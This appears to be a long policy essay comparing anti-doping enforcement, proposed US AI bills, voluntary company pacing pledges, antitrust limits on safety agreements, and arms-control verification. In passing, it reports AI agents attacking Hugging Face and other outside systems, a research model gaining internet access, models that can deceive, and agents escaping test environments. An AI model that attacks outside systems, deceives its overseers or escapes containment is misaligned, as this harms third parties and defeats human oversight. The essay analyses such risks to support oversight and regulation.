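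Without the whistleblower's copy of the Moscow laboratory's database, investigators would have had much more trouble showing that the official version was false. An AI regulator could get the same protection by requiring developers to deposit copies of test results and logs as soon as they produce them.

Appeals have protected clean athletes from weak evidence, and in the Knighton case an appeal corrected a domestic decision that arbitrators judged too lenient. An AI law that lets only developers appeal would protect them from weak evidence but wouldn't correct leniency. If a regulator wrongly left a dangerous model alone, someone else, such as a state government or the evaluator who had warned about the model, would need the right to challenge that decision. But rivals could use the same right to delay each other's products.

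Informants exposed the Russian scheme and suffered for it. The Stepanovs left Russia and lived in hiding, and the IOC would not let Stepanova compete in Rio because she had doped in the past. Since 2021 the Code has treated retaliation against informants as a violation. An AI company's internal reporting channel, like Stepanov's first option, leads back to the organisation that may be at fault. Employees also need access to an outside body with the power to investigate, which WADA did not have in 2010.

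### Three American bills

Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By early December, Congress had three major proposals, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and that none would override stronger state laws.

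| | Who tests models | Who can block a model | What a developer needs before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | No approval, and no binding federal safety standard |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval | Government approval |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | A model that meets federal safety standards |

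If the Commerce Department did nothing, a developer could go ahead under the FRONTIER bill but would have to wait under the MONITOR bill. MONITOR is therefore safer when the agency is slow or short of staff, though it has the usual drawbacks of licensing. For example, an agency under political pressure to clear the queue could approve everything.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan gives the most detailed description, which is of FRONTIER as it stood in July. Each of the largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer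 could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. On its own, that fine might be worth paying for a developer with sales of $30 billion a year, since it is about 12% of a day's revenue. But deliberate violations would also be crimes, which executives would find harder to ignore. The main weakness in the bill's enforcement is that developers choose and retain their verifiers. Licensing verifiers and reporting annually to Congress on their independence would reduce this problem, but assigning verifiers to developers would reduce it more.

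The SAFE AI Act avoids that problem by having government staff test models. They would do so before internal use as well as before release, so the tests could have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Celeste Maloy, its one Republican sponsor, said that it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

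All three bills give the Commerce Department the power to block a model. The President appoints the Secretary and can dismiss him at any time, so a president who wanted a model released could probably get it released.

### When companies write the rules

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) made this argument against Amodei's plan to slow AI development, calling it "a cartel with a chaplain". If audits and approvals cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with $30 billion in sales would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million in sales would spend a fifth.

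Exemptions for small companies can prevent much of this. In the July version of FRONTIER, only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of recent spending on AI would need a verifier, so the start-up would not have to pay for one. This makes the cost argument weaker against this bill than against rules that bind everyone. But exemptions leave a gap, because a cheap model from a small developer can also be dangerous.

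Established companies can also gain from rules that are too weak. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of allowing it. The draft would also have stopped states from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Hashim thought it better than FRONTIER on company security and on automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and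 the company would revise it.

This is some evidence that a company which publicly asks for regulation may still try to weaken the enforcer. Hashim's explanation is less cynical. He thinks Anthropic wanted to protect itself from the government after conflicts with the administration. That fear is reasonable, since an official who can stop any model can also stop one whose maker has offended the president. Requiring a court's permission first would make such abuse harder, but it would also delay action against a model that was already breaking into other people's systems. FRONTIER's procedure suits such an emergency better, because the Secretary can issue an order at once, but the order soon expires and a court can review it. For a slower decision, such as whether to license an unreleased model, there is usually time to hear the developer first.

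## Agreements among AI companies and the limits set by competition law

AI companies can promise to hold back without waiting for Congress. Professional cycling teams made a similar promise in July 2007, during a Tour de France full of doping scandals. A group of mostly French and German teams founded the Movement for Credible Cycling (MPCC, after its French name) and agreed to follow stricter rules than the World Anti-Doping Code.

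One of these rules concerned corticosteroids, which reduce pain and inflammation. The official rules let a rider race on them if he had a medical exemption. MPCC teams measured their riders' cortisol, a natural hormone whose level falls when someone takes such drugs, and a rider with a low level had to rest for at least eight days. Members also promised to wait two years after a doping ban of more than six months before signing the banned rider. A team with two doping cases within a year had to stop racing for a while.

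Many teams joined after the Armstrong report of 2012, and by 2014 more than half of the top division belonged, though Team Sky never joined. Some members had to give up a lot to follow the rules. In August 2014 the Italian team Lampre-Merida withdrew Chris Horner, the defending champion, on the eve of the Vuelta a España because of a low cortisol reading, although the official rules would have let him race. That autumn the Kazakh team Astana missed the Tour of Beijing after two of its riders tested positive for EPO.

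Both teams had left the movement by the end of 2015. Lampre-Merida left to keep Diego Ulissi, who was returning from a nine-month ban. Astana learned just before the 2015 Tour that its rider Lars Boom had low cortisol. It was too late to replace him, so Astana let him start and gave up its membership. The Dutch team LottoNL-Jumbo also left. It had lost a rider on the eve of the Giro d'Italia and questioned whether the cortisol test was reliable.

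The movement could do nothing to a team that left beyond causing it some bad publicity. Still, its stricter rules influenced, or at least anticipated, later official ones. It had campaigned against the painkiller tramadol, which cycling's federation banned in races from 2019 and WADA banned during competition from 2024. WADA also banned all corticosteroid injections during competition from 2022. By then, the movement's voluntary members had shown that teams could race under such rules.

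### The pledges of 2026

In July 2026, staff at frontier AI developers published an open letter in favour of pacing AI development so that safety work could keep up. They could not commit their employers to anything, but on 12 September the head of one of those companies took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei explained there why he had changed his mind. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can attack computers and can deceive, so researchers can learn from them. He now believed that spending an extra year or two on making AI systems act as intended could greatly reduce the risk. The need had also become more urgent because AI was increasingly building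 the next generation of AI.

Anthropic could let in embedded evaluators on its own, but the next step in Amodei's plan required it and its rivals in democratic countries to set common safety standards and limit how fast they made progress. Amodei called some forms of this coordination "legally challenging" and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals on the same day. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Altman's reply that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption".

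OpenAI had already paused some of its work. According to Axios, it announced on 18 August a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. A shorter but broader pause followed in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and that frontier training now runs without live internet access. These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals. But each pause followed a failure at OpenAI, just as Astana's absence from Beijing followed a failure of its own, and OpenAI alone decided when to start again.

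On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip designer Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
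2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Before the attack on Hugging Face, leaders at OpenAI did not grasp the significance of early warning signs. The board committee could help prevent a repeat of that failure. But the accord does not limit speed, as Gan pointed out.

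The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei calls it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks credits Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, said that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). On the day of the signing, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to attack outside systems.

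The cycling movement was weak, but anyone could see whether a team had broken its rules by letting a rider with low cortisol start a race. It is much harder to tell whether a company's internal controls are good enough, so a signatory of the accord could fall short without having to leave. However, the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and those meetings could produce more precise rules. The text also mentions that laws may follow.

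### Anthropic's delay and the waiting period

Anthropic went further on 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. It revealed that it had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve its work on alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developer intends. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

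Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable models. This is a trial of a rule that Amodei would like to see in law. The legal version would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. The rule is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement or understanding. Developers have long used models for small parts of AI development, such as writing code to filter data, so a complete ban would be hard to define. A waiting period lets them keep using existing models for these tasks, and gives people time to find faults in a new model before developers use it to help build its successor.

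Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The delayed training run can use everything the researchers learn in those six weeks, so the company loses only the help that the new model would have given them. If the new model would, hypothetically, have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back by about 2.5 days. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the time gained.

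A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, and each delay also holds back work on the next one. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to 14 days for as long as AI was taking over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. All the figures are medians of very wide ranges.

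Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, so both may be right. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would halve its lead but hardly change when anyone first builds a dangerous system. The delay may still be worthwhile for its stated purpose, since six weeks of security work can prevent a theft.

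Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company only sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term, and that at other times it has had less choice than outsiders could see. He also objects to the "race to the top", because a company that leads a race to raise its standards encourages the others to race.

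If every leading developer delayed by the same six weeks, none would fall behind the others. A shared delay could therefore be much longer, and could cover research as well as training. But rivals who agree to one may be breaking competition law.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

In an ordinary cartel, producers agree to sell less so that the price rises. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements to limit output are among the clearest violations. AI developers who agreed to slow down could harm customers without raising prices. A subscriber would still pay $20 a month, but for a weaker model than competition would have produced.

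The agreement might also help the companies and harm everyone else, as happened in the five-rival model when hazardous AI brought customers large benefits. The companies would probably call such an agreement a safety measure, and a judge could not easily distinguish it from one that prevents a disaster.

Competition authorities are also suspicious because the openness that makes safe development possible helps companies to overcharge. Economists explain stable price cartels in much the same way as Fudenberg and Koh explain pacing. Each member keeps its price high because the others would notice a cut and respond. Authorities therefore treat exchanges of confidential plans between rivals as a warning sign.

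American courts condemn the most obvious cartels without considering whether they had any benefits, but judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can reply that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit.

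Safety is hard to use as a defence under this rule. In the 1970s a national society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, holding that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An AI developer that defends an agreement by saying that competition makes everyone careless is making nearly the same argument.

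Competition authorities have accused carmakers of cooperating to avoid progress on safety or health. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American manufacturers of having agreed for years to delay equipment that reduces exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting that they had. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Competition law may therefore protect safety when rivals would otherwise compete to be safer, but endanger it when they compete by taking risks.

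A company that slows down by its own decision has made no agreement with its rivals, so Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses are lawful. The regular meetings under the White House accord carry more legal risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it. If the accord's members used their meetings to agree on a slower pace, a president's signature on the accord would probably not protect them either.

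### The lawsuit and the request for an exemption

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to the Associated Press, they argue that Anthropic made an illegal deal with OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, mostly on 12 September, when those three publicly responded to Amodei. They say their subscriptions are worth less if the companies develop AI more slowly than they would under competition.

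The damages could be large. If 10 million subscribers pay $240 a year and a court finds that a slowdown made the services worth 10% less to them, their losses are $240 million a year. American antitrust law triples that to $720 million.

But the subscribers first have to show that there was an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007, showing that companies behaved alike has not been enough, because each may have acted independently for the same reasons. Four executives can like the same proposal without agreeing to carry it out. There is also little sign of a joint slowdown. OpenAI launched a wide range of products on the day of the accord, and the companies have announced their pauses separately. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption could help the subscribers if he meant joint limits on speed, but he may only have meant that OpenAI would improve its own safeguards.

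The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or for an antitrust exemption, and the law protects such lobbying. But Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, did object, saying on 15 September that his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both at once. He believed the regulations would protect the leading companies from newcomers, and he stressed that this was his personal opinion.

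He is most concerned about combining an agreement to slow down with new regulation. If four leading developers agreed to slow down without new regulation, smaller rivals could catch up and take their customers, which would limit what the four could gain. Expensive licences or audits could remove that limit by keeping the smaller rivals out. The administration later made a similar accusation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than a waiver for certain conversations.

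Earlier in 2026, before Amodei's essay, senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Some opponents doubt the companies' motives, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

Others think the companies don't need an antitrust exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. One said that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another feared that technology would soon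 make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, whereas an agency can easily change its guidance. A third wanted no special treatment and preferred to regulate AI directly.

In 1980 an American fire safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes, who said that plastic was a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, and the proposal lost by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* that competition law applied to the steel pipe makers.

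Guidance usually takes the form of a business review letter. Companies describe a plan, and the Justice Department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge that plan. In July 2020 it told six drug companies that it would not object if they shared information about manufacturing antibody treatments for Covid-19. The companies had promised not to exchange prices, and the cooperation was to end with the pandemic. AI developers could ask for a similar letter about sharing warnings of dangerous faults.

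The best argument for an exemption is that such a letter binds only the department, so the subscribers or a state could still sue. Because of the risk of triple damages, a company's lawyers may advise it to avoid even lawful discussions. One of the Chamber's experts wanted either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination. The expert who thought a safety standards body could work within existing law conceded that legal uncertainty might discourage useful cooperation.

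An exemption for exchanging safety information therefore seems easier to defend than one for a joint slowdown. A warning that agents have found a way out of a common type of test environment helps every developer, and it doesn't require anyone to offer customers less. Congress could set a common speed itself instead of letting companies choose one, and voters could then hold it responsible for the result. Supporters of a broader exemption can answer that developers know the technology better and could act sooner.

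### Anti-doping rules before the courts

Anti-doping rules are also agreements that keep competitors out of a market, and athletes have challenged them on that ground. David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen finished first and second in a long-distance swimming race in Brazil in 1999, and both tested positive for the steroid nandrolone. The swimming federation banned them for four years, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport later cut the bans to two. The swimmers argued that eating meat from uncastrated pigs could have caused the positive tests, and that the limit of two nanograms per millilitre of urine was too low. They complained to the European Commission that the rules violated competition law.

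A lower European court held in 2004 that anti-doping rules concerned only sport, so competition law did not apply. On 18 July 2006 the EU Court of Justice disagreed in *Meca-Medina and Majcen v Commission*. A rule that can end a swimmer's career affects his business as well as his sport. The court then asked three questions:

- Does the rule serve a legitimate aim?
- Does the restriction on competition follow naturally from that aim?
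- Does the rule restrict competition more than the aim requires?

Fair and healthy sport was a legitimate aim, and a ban needs penalties to be effective. The court found no evidence that the nandrolone limit was stricter than necessary, since studies had found natural levels below it. The swimmers also had not shown that the penalties were excessive, so they lost. But after the judgment, a sports federation could no longer defend a rule just by saying it was about doping.

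This approach gives safety more weight than the American engineers' case does, and an AI standard might pass the same three questions. But in December 2023, in a case about a proposed football league, the European Superleague, the Court of Justice held that the approach does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. Such agreements are lawful only if they produce benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, contain no unnecessary restrictions and leave enough competition in the market. A promise by all leading developers not to train a larger model before a certain date might well fall under this stricter test, but a promise to test models for dangerous abilities probably would not.

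Sports bodies can also point out that a race needs common rules to take place, so rules on who may compete help create the product that spectators pay for. AI companies cannot use this argument, because they can sell their models without any agreement.

In June 2025 the swimming federation, World Aquatics, adopted a rule that let it exclude athletes, coaches, officials and anyone else who took part in or supported an event that allows doping. In August the organisers of the Enhanced Games, one such event, sued World Aquatics, USA Swimming and WADA in New York for up to $800 million, arguing that the three had organised an illegal boycott. A judge dismissed the complaint in November 2025 because the organisers had not set out an adequate case, without ruling that all such exclusions are lawful.

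The rule could be vulnerable under the European test because it lets World Aquatics exclude a swimmer who enters the Enhanced Games without taking any drugs. The federation can reply that it cannot know who stayed clean, and that a swimmer who doped there might keep some of the added muscle long after tests could detect the drug. It would have a stronger case against an athlete who had doped than against a coach who had only attended.

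### What a lawful safety agreement would contain

These cases suggest how developers could reduce the legal risk of an agreement. The exact wording matters a great deal:

| Risky promise | Why it is risky | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| No member trains a larger model before July | It limits output whether or not a model is dangerous | Each member trains when it has passed a published security test |
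| Members tell one another their launch plans | It helps them to coordinate products and prices | An independent evaluator tells the others only who has passed |
| Nvidia sells no chips to companies that refuse to join | It is a boycott of outsiders | Anyone can join on equal terms, and governments deal with those who don't |
| The rule lasts until all members agree to end it | It may outlast the danger | The rule ends after a year unless new evidence supports it |

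The members would also need evidence of the particular danger, penalties proportionate to the violation, and an independent appeal. A business review letter would further reduce the legal risk. A well-meant rule can easily go too far. For example, cycling's MPCC teams promised not to hire riders after their bans had ended. That promise was an agreement among employers, and it punished riders a second time.

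An agreement to delay release until a model passes a safety test gives developers an economic reason to improve safety, unlike an agreement on a fixed date. Suppose two developers must show that their agents cannot escape from a test environment before releasing them. The more careful developer needs three weeks and the other needs ten. The first can release its model seven weeks earlier, so both have a reason to get better at containing agents. If both had agreed to a ten-week pause instead, better safety work would not have let either release sooner. The test condition works only if the test is hard to fool.

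Likewise, if the banks agreed not to use loan agents for a year, applicants would wait longer for loans, and the competition authorities would probably object. But the banks could develop a common test for wrongful refusals, publish it and let each bank launch its agent as soon as the agent passed. They would not be allowed to agree on how much to charge for loans or whom to refuse.

The agreements with the least legal risk may do little to slow AI down. Lifland doubts that safety conditions are enough, because nobody can yet measure a model's risks without relying on disputed judgements. He would prefer to limit the computing power that developers use for AI research. That is easier to measure, but a private agreement to do it would closely resemble a cartel's production quota. A joint waiting period would be somewhat easier to defend, since it leaves developers free to sell the new model,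 but it would last just as long for a safe model as for a dangerous one.

A law avoids this difficulty. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the companies would be obeying the government and would not need to agree with each other. Amodei's second essay proposes legislation of this kind and says that Anthropic hopes to formalise its own first steps over time. An American law would still leave developers in other countries free to go ahead.

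## Agreements among states

To bind developers everywhere, governments would have to make an agreement with one another and keep it. States are harder to hold to an agreement than athletes or companies. A sports federation can bar an athlete from its championships, and a regulator can take away a bank's licence, but nobody can bar a state from competing for security. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, can each veto them. Even in sport, where officials decide who enters the Olympics, the Russian state hid doping for years. Most of the ways states can punish one another, such as sanctions, an arms race or war, also hurt the state that uses them.

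Security also depends more on relative position than profit does. A bank that is slower than its rival may still make enough money, but a country with a weaker army than its enemy may lose territory or its independence. Security is not entirely relative, though. A country with 200 nuclear warheads that would survive a surprise attack can probably deter an enemy with 3,000 warheads about as well as an enemy with 300.

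In what political scientists call the *security dilemma*, one state arms to feel safer, its neighbour feels less safe and arms too, and both have spent money without gaining security. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) notes that Robert Jervis analysed this in 1978 both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a "stag hunt", another name for the assurance game. If states are in an assurance game, good inspections might be enough for them to hold back. Dasdan compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and judges AI less favourable for coordination on most of them.

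### The pressure on armies

During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, an AI system from the software company Palantir that helps find and select targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, although planners may have checked many targets before the war.

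One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, but said a human makes the final decision. If the error came from an old database entry, the school might still have been hit under a slower process, but people would have had more time to act on the warnings.

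The war shows what an army can gain from speed and what it may give up. It is weaker evidence that rivalry drives adoption, because the United States was not trying to catch up with Iranian AI. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. It aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November that DefenseScoop (2026) described.

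The war between Russia and Ukraine is a clearer case of action and reaction. Dasdan notes that both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones while international talks on governing such weapons continued. But countries at war would probably build more of any weapon that worked, whether or not the enemy had it.

### Why arms control is rare

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals that cut their forces in proportion could keep the same balance of power and save much of the money, but they seldom agree to do so, usually, it is thought, because each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that this fear is only part of the explanation, since a state could remove it by letting inspectors look everywhere. They argue that states refuse such inspections because the inspectors would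 also learn how to attack them.

A deal therefore has to meet two conditions. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. In an example with invented numbers, a state gains 6 by arming secretly if nobody notices and loses 4 if it is caught. With a detection probability of *q*, it keeps the deal if

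4*q* ≥ 6(1 − *q*), so *q* ≥ 0.6.

Suppose the rival's satellites and spies bring *q* only to 0.2, and inspectors have to provide the rest. Without inspections, an attack would leave the rival 5 worse off than the deal does. But inspections also expose bases and weaknesses, so every ten percentage points they add to *q* make an attack more attractive by 1. The rival then prefers attacking only if *q* is above 0.7, so any level of inspection that brings *q* to between 0.6 and 0.7 supports a deal. If every ten points made an attack more attractive by 2, the rival would prefer attacking once *q* passed 0.45, which is below the 0.6 that a deal requires. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides, even though both would be better off with a deal.

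Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security service that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

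Battleships were easier to limit than armies and air forces. They took years to build, often in open shipyards, so the great powers could agree on limits in the 1920s and 1930s and rely on spies and newspapers to check compliance. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, because a factory could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how little it had, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

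All spending in the study's arms races adds up to almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the fear of exposure cannot have caused all of it. Some rivals may not want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to an agreement in principle before it makes sense to ask how to verify it. Vaynman's later book also gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that uncertainty from political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

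### A treaty without inspections and a treaty with them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspections. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought them of little military use, so it was willing to sign without a way to detect violations. The Soviet Union also signed, and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

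In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outside monitoring had failed to prove that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed it after defecting to Britain in 1989, as insiders have done in many doping scandals. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

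This largely fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment, so satellite images could not show whether the Soviet Union was complying, and it cheated. Later attempts to add inspections failed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch determined cheats but could expose secrets of its biological defences and drug companies. The theory explains less well why states signed a ban they could not verify. The best explanation is probably that the American government thought it had little to lose.

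The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were on mobile launchers that could be hidden from satellites. Coe and Vaynman recount that the United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets.

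The final treaty had narrower inspections. At a missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones. In the numerical example, this means each extra ten points of detection helps an attacker less. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

The treaty also fits Perry World House's view. Soviet leaders accepted inspections after deciding that their generals were hiding their own incompetence more than military secrets. Mikhail Gorbachev may have reached that conclusion more readily because he already wanted a deal.

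Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. American intelligence had detected the missile without inspectors, but detection did not stop Russia from deploying it. NIPP (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to preserve the arms control process. The five years between the accusation and the withdrawal are consistent with that, although the government also spent them trying to bring Russia back into compliance. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, adds that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Although inspections can help states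 reach an agreement, they cannot make a state stay in one it no longer wants.

### What this means for AI

Data centres for training frontier models are large, slow to build and hard to hide. The use of a finished model is harder to verify, because an inspector may be unable to tell a harmless use from a dangerous one. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that agreement is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is important throughout both the armed forces and the economy. AI has both features. The same chips can serve a hospital and a target-finding system, so thorough inspections would reveal a great deal besides violations.

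Some of the verification methods proposed for AI could serve the same purpose as the sensor at the missile factory. An encrypted test that gives an inspector only a "pass" or "fail" result reveals little about how a model works. But an inspector who visits the building still learns where it is and how it gets its power, which would help an enemy destroy it.

### Four proposals

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. The institute argues that such an AI would probably cause human extinction. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research first and negotiate with China afterwards.

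*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies instead on the threat of sabotage. The three expect states to disable any rival project that seems close to giving its owner dominance, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Amodei wants democracies to slow down together while keeping advanced chips from China and seeking its cooperation on safety.

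| | Terms | Verification | If a state cheats or refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scher and colleagues** | No training above 10²⁴ operations, approval needed above 10²², and limits on research | Inspectors at data centres, chip tracking, interviews, whistleblowers and spies | Sanctions, then other means of disrupting the project |
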